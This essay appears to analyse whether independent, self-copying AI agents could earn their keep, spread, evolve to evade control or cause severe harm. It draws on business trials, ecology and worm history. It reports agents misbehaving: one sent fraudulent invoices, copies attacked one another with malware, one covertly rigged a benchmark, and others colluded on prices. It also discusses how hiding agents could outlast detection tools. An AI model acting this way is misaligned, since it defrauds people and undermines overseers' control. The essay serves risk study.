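Agents have become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

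The improvement from 2.5% to 41.3% reduces the average number of attempts an agent needs to produce one acceptable project from 40 to about 2.4. If each attempt costs $10, the cost per acceptable project falls from $400 to about $24.

But agents in the index are given their projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, and clients who receive poor work more than half the time may not come back. The best models can also cost too much. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that the price of Fable 5.2 isn't justified for many tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

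#### Simulated and sheltered businesses

Models make money fairly reliably in simulations. Vending-Bench 2 starts each model with $500, and the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, ends the simulated year with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace models would need nearly five more years to catch up, though a linear projection that long is unreliable in such a fast-moving field.

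In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran small, real shops in the company's offices and came close to making them work. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, losing weeks became rare. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped a lot. Giving it an AI manager helped less, because the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

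Those shops were far from independent. People stocked the shelves, and the agent had to ask a human before buying anything. It also had a steady supply of customers who worked in the building.

#### Businesses that had to find customers

Agents have done worse when they had to find their own customers.

| Trial | Duration | Sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café in Stockholm | About four weeks | $5,700 | Spent more than $16,000 |
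| An existing phone app | 24 hours | No new revenue | Lost $447 |
| Seven new businesses | 72 hours | $0 | Spent about $3,160, including model use |
| Fifteen new businesses | 77 hours | $826 | Lost $2,742 before model use |

The café's spending included set-up costs, so it might still recover. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its AI manager also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs, which ran the café, also opened a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's AI manager received $100,000 and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September 2026, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

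Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the phone app trial, which went wrong in a similar way. The agent improved the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. In Bottleneck Labs' later 72-hour trial, seven agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. Almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial.

In the latest and most informative trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but lost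 an average of $203 per business.

Fable may not be far from covering its business spending. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. Every sale came from online advertising, and only 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, Fable would have taken in about $1,642. That would leave a loss of $69, plus the cost of 77 hours of model use, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

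These trials show that current models have more trouble finding customers than making things to sell. They were too short to show whether agents would fail over a year, since few human founders make a profit in their first three days either.

#### Has any agent covered its own costs?

The documented cases are weak. In September 2026, one agent emailed strangers to ask for freelance work that would pay for its tokens. Bronsdon hired it for $8, as described in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (2026). That would pay for eight hours at a dollar an hour, the lowest running cost that Qu and colleagues cite.

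Qu and colleagues also mention a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running the agent for a week at a dollar an hour would cost $168, so it could have made a small profit, but Qu and colleagues don't give its actual costs. Websites tend to stop paying for mass-produced posts once they notice them.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became what the BBC called a crypto millionaire. At a dollar an hour for computing, a million dollars would keep an agent running for more than a century without further income. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, usually launching joke cryptocurrencies. Truth Terminal's copies would not have the same luck, because a thousandth chatbot with a wallet would attract much less attention than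 the first.

### Why rivals would take most of the profit

Better models would raise agents' earnings less than the trials suggest, because everyone else can use the same models. Suppose a job requires $3 of computing and an independent agent charges $10. A freelancer or company with the same model can offer to do it for $9, and others can undercut them until the price is only a little above cost. Some customers will give the task to a chatbot themselves instead of hiring anyone.

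*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents should be competitive at tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a human. This gives them an advantage over people who work unaided, but not over a company that runs the same agent, since the company doesn't need to pay the agent a wage either. The company can also sign contracts, open ordinary bank accounts and build on an existing reputation.

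Sellers could agree to keep prices up, but such agreements are hard to maintain. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate independent agents. They can survive without profit as long as they cover their costs and keep some savings, whereas a company's owners expect a return. But agents need profit to pay for copies of themselves, so in a very competitive market they might support themselves for years without becoming more numerous.

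An agent much more capable than its rivals could escape this. If it needed only $1 of computing for a job that costs others $3, it could charge the market price and keep at least $2. A rented model is unlikely to provide a lasting lead, because the provider sells it to everyone. The agent would need something its rivals couldn't get, such as an unreleased model or better methods that it had developed and kept secret. A developer's lead over its rivals can also be short. Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones on Vending-Bench 2 by about 111 days.

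Agents could also undercut lawful rivals by not paying costs such as taxes, refunds and computing bills. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent set to maximise revenue may find crime more profitable than honest work. In the trial with seven businesses, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached its email limit and began invoicing strangers for work they hadn't ordered. It sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. One payment of the average amount, $247, would have covered nearly two days of model use at the trial's average rate.

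Fraud on that scale attracts attention quickly. Recipients of the agents' messages complained, an email company blocked the Qwen agent's account, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the run. Breaking the law also gives an agent no advantage over human criminals, who can use the same models on the same victims. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected the first clumsy replicators to take most of the easiest money from unsophisticated crypto scams and waste it on tokens, leaving less for more capable replicators later.

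## Which limits carry over to AI agents

Competition for income limits independent agents much as competition for light limits weeds. Other limits on species and malware may constrain agents less, because agents can invent new methods and plan ahead. The table compares species, malware and agents on seven factors. "Weakens" means that more capable models would loosen the limit.

| Factor | Species | Worms and botnets | AI agents | Does the limit hold for agents? |
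|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of resources | What their bodies can use | Machines with particular flaws | Whatever they can buy, rent or break into, if it can run or reach a model | Weakens |
| Speed of adaptation | Many generations | As fast as a programmer works | Hours or days | Weakens |
| Enemies that adapt | Predators and diseases, often slowly | Security teams | Security teams with the same models | Probably holds, strength unknown |
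| Rivals with the same abilities | Similar species nearby | Other malware | Companies, criminals and other agents | Probably holds while good models are widely available |
| Relations among copies | From supercolonies to constant fighting | Rival versions fight | Depends on their instructions | Unknown |
| Power to change conditions | Sometimes great, but unplanned except in humans | Very little | Planned, with little success so far | Weakens, but nobody knows how far |
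| Dependence on infrastructure others run | Usually none | Complete | Complete | Holds for now |

### Inventing new ways to spread

Code Red could infect only web servers with one particular flaw, and Hajime grew only when its operator gave it a new way into devices. An AI agent can rent a server, guess a password or exploit a flaw published that morning, and if one approach fails, it can try another. Guan and colleagues' worm already did some of this by writing attacks on flaws published after its model's training ended.

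Hardware still limits which machines an agent can run on, because its model needs a processor with enough memory. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post about self-replicating AI, puts the price of a cluster that can run a frontier model at about a million dollars. The range of usable machines depends on how small a model can be and still do the whole job. If a model could run on an ordinary laptop and spread to other laptops that had not been prepared for it, this limit would mostly disappear.

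Agents also have to find new methods before defenders close the old ones. A small model shows how fast they would need to be. Suppose a method works for *D* days on average, and the agents find a new one every *F* days on average, at random times. The share of time in which they have no working method is

e^(−D/F)

Let the population grow by 3% a day while it has at least one working method and shrink by 5% a day while it has none. In the table, each method lasts 30 days.

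| Average time to find a new method | Share of time with a working method | Average daily change |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 39% | −1.9% |
| 30 days | 63% | About zero |
| 10 days | 95% | +2.6% |

These agents need about one new method a month. A worm that nobody updates gets no new methods, so, like Conficker, it declines as people patch or replace their machines.

Only the ratio of *D* to *F* matters in this model, so if AI lets agents find methods three times as fast and defenders close them three times as fast, the agents gain nothing. Researchers could measure both numbers by recording how often an unaided agent finds a new way into common software and how long each method keeps working on most machines. The average would hide some neglected devices, such as old television boxes that may never receive a patch, however quickly somebody writes one.

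### Could agents evolve to escape control?

An individual agent can change its methods, and a population of agents might also evolve. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, describes AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that copy themselves best become common.

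They argue that evolving AI could be dangerous well below human-level intelligence. Biology supports this, since viruses can be dangerous without any intelligence. Very simple digital systems support it too. In Tierra, a digital world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, some programs evolved into parasites of others, and further parasites then evolved to exploit those.

Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control favors the agents that evade it. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and a security tool that removes most agents would leave those it can't find. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one copy a week, and at the end of each week a tool removes 90% of ordinary agents but only half of a rare variant that hides better. The number of ordinary agents would fall by 80% a week while the number of variants held steady,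 so the variant would eventually make up most of the population.

| Week | Ordinary agents | Better hiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,980 | 100 |
| 2 | 396 | 100 |
| 3 | 79 | 100 |

By the third week, most of the surviving agents are good at hiding, as Müller and colleagues would predict. But the total has fallen from 10,000 to 179, and the number of hiders is not growing. It would grow only if the tool caught fewer than half of them. Imperfect control can therefore succeed as long as it keeps the reproduction number of even the best hiders below one. Defenders would have to improve their tool whenever a variant appeared that could beat it.

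*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports a belief in agriculture that farmers can slow resistance by using chemicals to contain pests rather than eradicate them. But it also finds cases where containing a disease fails sooner than treating it aggressively. Containment partly depends on ordinary pests competing with resistant ones, so it would help against AI agents only if they competed for the same machines.

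#### Breeding and natural selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already disputed a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that competition among AI developers would weaken human safety measures and favour selfish systems. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit them.

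Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that these conditions are only a minimum, which dog breeding also meets. They treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case because engineers foresee some effects of their changes, replace whole designs at once and borrow ideas from competitors. People can also breed for obedience. Most computer viruses are marginal cases too, because they copy themselves without the variation that selection needs. Agents are likely to vary more because they can rewrite their own instructions and notes.

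Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the results, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry makes a similar reply in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

The two sides disagree most about whether breeders would stay in control. Müller and colleagues say that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect the farmers' control over them, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control over animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak test, though, because they can only choose moves. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 are more relevant.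 Anthropic had trained them to follow instructions, and they caused trouble while trying to do so. This suggests that breeding for obedience isn't enough to keep agents within limits, but not that the models had evolved a drive to escape.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but a million uses would produce about ten. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepts that developers may not understand what they are selecting, and notes that dog breeders didn't either. But unlike a breeder's mistake, which affected one litter, a developer's can reach millions of people in a day.

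Open-weight models also let hobbyists and criminals act as breeders. Boudry thinks this variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve in one dangerous direction, just as different breeders produced both poodles and greyhounds. That is plausible for AI systems as a whole, but only one person has to select for evasion and release the result for a self-copying population to start.

Boudry expects some agents to "go feral" eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing and precaution. Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society justifies regulation now, while Boudry warns that too much caution also does harm, as he thinks it did with nuclear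 power.

Evidence from an isolated network could settle part of the dispute. If later generations of agents survived attempts to remove them for longer than earlier ones did, because of an inherited change, selection would be making them harder to control. If survival improved only after a person rewrote the agents, people would still be breeding them.

### Defenders and rivals with the same models

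Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, with obedient AI systems hunting down feral ones. He points out that defenders have usually caught up with computer viruses long before every computer was infected. The Slammer worm is a partial exception because it ran short of vulnerable machines to infect before anyone reacted.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that the internet will become a complex ecology of attacking and defending agents. A thief needs to break into only one machine once, but a growing population of agents has to keep breaking into new ones, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Defenders also know their own networks and can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But many household devices have nobody defending them.

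No published experiment shows how much these advantages matter. Researchers could find out by adding defending agents to an experiment like the one by Guan and colleagues and using the same model on both sides. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show which side gains more from better AI.

Feral agents would also have rivals. Boudry contrasts them with early humans, who drove several large mammals to extinction and had no equally clever animal to compete with. Competition would strongly limit the agents as long as companies and governments can use models at least as good as theirs. It would fail to do so, at least for a while, if the agents were running a model far ahead of everyone else's. The measure to watch is how long competitors lack access to the best model.

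Rivals that use the same model may compete less than expected. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold identical goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Such collusion could leave independent agents more money for copies, although one outside seller could undermine it by charging less.

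### When copies of one model fight

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, copies of one AI model attacked one another. Argentine ants benefit from not fighting their nestmates, and one might expect the copies to cooperate too, because they are more alike than any two ants.

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model on a shared machine. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the same Python program in a different language from the others. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

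Every model tested soon treated the other agents' interference as deliberate. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Some disguised malicious code as another agent's work. According to Anthropic, the sabotage included increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. But greater ability didn't always make agents gentler, since those running Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace.

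Anthropic built the conflict into the test by giving the agents incompatible tasks. A population that copied itself would probably pass on the same instructions to every copy, so its members might have fewer reasons to conflict. The test shows that identical models don't always cooperate, but not how often copies would conflict outside a laboratory. A more informative test would give every copy the same goal but provide too few machines for all of them.

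Other evidence suggests that agents cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* relays a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports on research into apparent loyalty between models, which some experts think is just imitation of human social behaviour. If copies reliably help one another, their motive makes no difference to the population's growth.

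#### How well do cooperating copies work together?

Crawley and Tanaka's population threshold depends on agents becoming more successful as they pool their efforts. Anthropic's other tests suggest that this benefit varies a lot. In one, 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but they were told to search only the core of each project. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those core areas. Within them, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token, so much of the team's advantage came from being free to search elsewhere.

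Sharing information is harder when the group already leans towards the wrong answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the decisive facts among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

Similar copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a branch of their code. If copies are as likely to pick the same hiding place, a defender who finds one will know where to look for the rest. New Zealand's Argentine ants may have had a similar weakness. AI copies with different notes and experience would be harder to catch this way.

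### Planning changes to their surroundings

Faya enriched the soil for its competitors, and cyanobacteria couldn't stop making oxygen when the oxygen harmed them. But an AI agent can predict what a change will do, compare it with alternatives and abandon it if it goes badly.

In the earlier equation for a changing carrying capacity, *b* was the extra room each member of a population creates. For most species, biology and local conditions determine *b*, but agents could look for ways to increase it. They might set up a marketplace that attracts more customers, persuade a company to rely on their software, or support a rule that keeps competitors out.

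In Anthropic's test with conflicting tasks, an agent gained control of a shared resource by influencing the rules, without forcing anyone out. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to choose a programming language by measuring how fast each version of the program ran. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted the result and handed over the program, abandoning what their users had asked for. The stakes were trivial, and the Rust agent's opponents were copies of itself, which may be easier to persuade than human opponents.

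In another test, planning had the opposite result. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, or about one job for every 20,000 requests. Each agent had a sensible reason to ask more often, but together they made the system almost useless. In the equation, *b* would be negative. Agents that can plan for themselves may still need a way to plan as a group, and agents that ran real businesses have mostly planned badly even on their own.

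People may change some conditions in AI agents' favor. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes a hypothetical future in which institutions have handed many decisions to AI. By then, people might have lost the skills to make those decisions, and removing the systems would be costly and complicated. AI could become dominant this way without replicating, because people would install the systems themselves. An escaped agent would have more trouble becoming indispensable, at least while its customers had a legal alternative.

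To demonstrate this power convincingly, agents would have to give up some immediate income to change a market or a network, end up with more resources as a result, and keep them while others tried to reverse the change. An experiment could compare two groups of agents in the same simulated economy, only one of which could change the economy's rules. If that group consistently supported more copies, the limit would be weakening.

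### Chips, electricity and networks

Most wild plants need nothing that people maintain, but AI agents need chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, all of which people keep running. Even if a population of agents seized a whole data centre, a power cut could quickly stop it, and it would shrink if it couldn't get spare parts. If a fifth of its processors failed each year, about a third would remain after five years and a tenth after ten.

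In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone that would remove this limit. A self-sufficient AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which she thinks is plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she writes that it would include factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to run them. This is a much stricter standard than paying for servers, since an agent that rents a server still relies on the people who repair it.

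A chip plant that ran for a year without human workers would be strong evidence that the limit was weakening. Its machines would have to repair one another, and its suppliers would eventually have to work without people too. Agents can already rent servers through websites, but that is not evidence of this kind.

People may not be able to stop AI agents even if the agents physically depend on them. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them, partly because farmers couldn't easily act together to withhold it. Agents on rented servers share equipment with hospitals, shops and banks, so switching everything off would harm many others. People's power over the agents therefore depends on whether hosting companies can identify the agents and cut them off without disrupting ordinary customers. The companies could test this in a drill by trying to find and remove harmless test agents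 spread across several providers.

### Turning ecological models into warning signs

Regulators would benefit from measures that give early warning of agents escaping these limits. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such measures in theoretical ecology, deriving three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. It also discusses the approach's limitations and its use in policy.

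Ecosystem models can represent something that counts of agents leave out, namely how one group affects another. The standard textbook model of two competitors illustrates both the appeal and the difficulty. It is a general example, separate from Geist and colleagues' indicators. Let *N* be the number of independent agents and *M* the number of agents that companies run:

dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + aM)/K)

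dM/dt = sM(1 − (M + cN)/K)

*K* is the number of agents of either kind that could survive without the other kind, and *r* and *s* are the two kinds' growth rates. *a* measures how much room each company agent takes from the independent agents, and *c* measures how much each independent agent takes from the company agents. In the table, *K* is 1,000 and *a* is 0.5.

| Value of *c* | Independent agents | Company agents |
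|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.9 | 909 | 182 |
| 1.1 | 1,000 | 0 |

A fairly small change in *c* separates coexistence from complete displacement. Ecologists can estimate such numbers for plants by growing two species together and apart. Nobody has measured them for independent agents competing with companies, and the values could change with the next AI model release. An indicator based on a model like this is only as reliable as those estimates. It also requires deciding what counts as a member, which is easy for trees but harder for an agent that can split into ten temporary copies and merge their notes an hour later.

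Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for five properties that are easier to observe:

- the system can start new copies or instances of itself;
- changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- it can produce variation, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself;
- some versions do better than others because of rewards, sales or success at avoiding removal;
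- it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or similar means.

They would also require developers to keep records of each system's lineage, run agents in isolated environments and carry out shutdown tests planned in advance. The lineage records would help show whether the agents were evolving or a person was breeding them. The five properties are useful for deciding which systems to examine, but none measures how quickly agents disappear, so a system could have all five and still have a reproduction number below one.

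### What species can tell us about designed systems

Every species that persists but stays marginal is a counterexample to the general claim that anything self-sustaining will take over. Species also show which quantities to measure, such as losses, carrying capacity and the effect of each member, but they are a poor basis for estimating probabilities for AI.

The success rates of introduced species don't carry over directly to AI agents, because an agent isn't like a randomly chosen introduced species. Developers choose an agent's abilities, and defenders choose how to respond. Thousands of agents may also run the same model, so we would learn less about AI in general from observing them than we would learn about life from observing as many species.

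Whether self-sustaining capability seems likely to lead to dominance can depend on which species AI agents are compared with. Among the millions of living species, only humans have gained planned control over conditions almost everywhere. But humans are also the only living species that accumulates technology over generations on a large scale, so the proportion in that group is one out of one. Advanced agents may belong in that group, and a single case can't provide a reliable rate.

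Another base rate, the frequency of major transitions in evolution, is a poor guide to the chance of one this century because it doesn't account for the invention of computers. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions over nearly 4 billion years. Spread evenly, eight transitions would give any one century about a one in five million chance of another, whether or not computers existed yet.

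*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* also argues from base rates that powerful AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because species with different interests usually treat one another in one of these ways. People, for example, protect bees, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. The essay argues that more ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or work with one.

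The argument is right that power doesn't automatically lead to conflict. But most pairs of species have little to do with each other, so counting them makes peaceful outcomes look very common. Cases where one species wanted land that others occupied would be more relevant, and the essay acknowledges that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species. Greater ability also doesn't necessarily make every option easier by the same amount.

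Boudry finds it reassuring that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But we see this so rarely partly because a parasite that kills off its only host usually dies out too, leaving fewer such pairs for biologists to find. A parasite can also do much more harm to a host that is new to it. A fungus that people spread around the world has contributed to the apparent extinction of about 90 amphibian species, most of which had no history of living with it.

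An artificial organism might be less dangerous if it is very different from existing life. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* argues that predators and parasites usually need specialised adaptations that evolve through long contact with their victims, and that radically different organisms would be unlikely to compete for the same niches. AI agents are physically unlike animals in almost every respect, but they are already well adapted to the environment in which they would compete, because they learn from human writing and use human money, software and servers.

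Agents also differ from species in what drives them to reproduce. *Instrumental succession* points out that natural selection has shaped animals' minds around reproduction, while engineers design AI systems. An agent may be able to copy itself but never try, in which case its reproduction number is zero. Boudry stresses that today's systems have narrow, programmed goals, unlike the lasting drives of animals.

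An agent could still make copies because somebody told it to, or because more copies would help with another task. A commenter on Boudry's essay says that escaped agents would be feral, not wild. Feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, and escaped agents might likewise start out with their training to refuse harmful requests. But a person who releases an agent built on an open-weight model can remove that training first.

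## Severe harm without dominance

AI agents could cause severe harm even if they never dominate anything. A house fire, for example, lasts a few hours and controls nothing, but it can kill everyone inside.

Harm is what others lose, whether lives, money or whole species. It can be large or small regardless of how far a system spreads, how long it persists or how much it controls. Conficker infected millions of computers and lasted for years, but its creators never used it for a major attack. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya infected far fewer computers and spread mostly within a day, yet Halstead and Righetti think they may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. In the impact formula, these two worms had a modest range and abundance but a very large effect per infected machine.

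### A fungus that kills amphibians

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It probably came from Asia, and people have carried it around the world. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked chytrid disease to declines in at least 501 species, about 6.5% of all described amphibians. Of these, 90 are extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. (A related fungus caused one of the 501 declines.)

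The losses can be very fast. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* reports that Dominica lost over 85% of its mountain chickens, a species of large frog, in less than 18 months. At that rate, the population halves about every six and a half months.

The spread of the fungus is a poor guide to the harm it does. According to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, researchers have found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 species sampled. At least 870 of the infected species are therefore not among the 501 in decline. Scheele and colleagues found no reported declines in Asia.

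Other biologists dispute the figure of 501. By Scheele and colleagues' own ratings, only 23 of the declines had robust surveys from before and after, while about 12% relied on expert opinion alone. When Lambert et al. (2020) tried to reproduce the ratings from the published data, more than half changed, many dropping to expert opinion only. Scheele and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* (2020) that this reassessment ignored much of their evidence and cast doubt even on well-documented declines. The exact number is hard to trust if outsiders can't check it, but both sides agree that the fungus has done amphibians serious harm.

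The fungus gained very little from this. It feeds and reproduces in living skin, so a dead frog soon stops being useful to it. A disease that kills most of its hosts usually runs short of new ones before it wipes them out, but this fungus also lives in species that tolerate it. Suppose tolerant frogs in a stream expose each frog of a vulnerable species to a 10% risk of death every month, however rare the vulnerable frogs become. Without births, 1,000 of them would fall to about 23 in three years. The fungus would lose one host species and survive in the others.

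### Chestnut blight

The American chestnut was once a dominant tree in the forests of the eastern United States. In the late nineteenth century, people accidentally brought in an Asian fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*. According to *Transmission of Cryphonectria Hypovirus 1 (CHV1) to Cryphonectria radicalis*, the fungus killed more than 3.5 billion chestnuts in 50 years. The chestnut now survives there only as sprouts from old roots.

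This fungus gained more from the damage than the chytrid did. It grows through the inner bark until it cuts off everything above, and it produces spores on the wounds, so killing bark gives it food and a place to reproduce. But it destroyed most of its future food supply, because the sprouts usually catch the disease before they grow into large trees. Oaks and other trees took over the space, and the fungus had no control over which ones did.

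*Cryphonectria parasitica Detections in England, Jersey, and Guernsey during 2020–2023* notes that the same fungus has little effect on Japanese and Chinese chestnuts. Nobody studying the fungus only in Asia could have predicted that it would kill 3.5 billion trees elsewhere.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Two worms used them within about two months.

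The WannaCry worm, which North Korea apparently released to raise money, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Before encrypting, it checked for a live page at a nonsense web address and stopped if it found one. About seven hours into the attack, security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address and unintentionally prevented most of the damage. By then, the worm had infected about 230,000 computers.

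Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost the world about $1 billion, and possibly as much as $4 billion. The attackers received about $250,000 in bitcoin, so they did at least $4,000 of damage for every dollar they collected.

Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine, where about three-quarters of its roughly 670,000 infections occurred. The worm also reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in Maersk's Ukrainian office, and it harmed companies in Russia itself. Its ransom demand was fake, because nobody could recover the files. The damage served Russia's aims in Ukraine but didn't help the worm spread, since a wiped computer can't infect others.

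The estimate of about $10 billion for NotPetya rests mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues. They found that eight companies outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion directly, and that businesses further down their supply chains lost another $7.3 billion. Four-fifths of the estimated cost therefore fell on businesses that depended on the victims, and a count of infected computers would not include those losses. The study leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments, which lowers its total, but it may also count sales that moved to competitors, which would raise it. A less reliable method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to his country, gives a total of $2.6 billion.

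#### How much worse could they have been?

WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when Hutchins registered the address. If the worm had kept up that pace for another eight hours, it would have infected about 24 million computers and, at the same cost per computer, done $210 billion of damage.

Halstead and Righetti think the highest figures from this method are unrealistic. Defenders would have disconnected machines, and a company that has to shut down when a tenth of its computers fail loses much less when the rest fail too. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a similar worm encrypts between about 30 million and 73 million computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. (One of their own lower estimates contains a slip. Replacing 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion.)

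Worst-case versions of either worm could have cost an estimated $100 billion in 2017. Even the most severe Lloyd's scenario involves less than 4% of the world's computers.

### Estimating the harm from AI-assisted worms

Halstead and Righetti built a risk model to estimate how much AI could add to this danger. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a worm that destroys data by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to do so that year. If the result for class *i* is *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one attack is

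P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected damage is *P* times the damage from an attack. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might lead to better security or inspire imitators.

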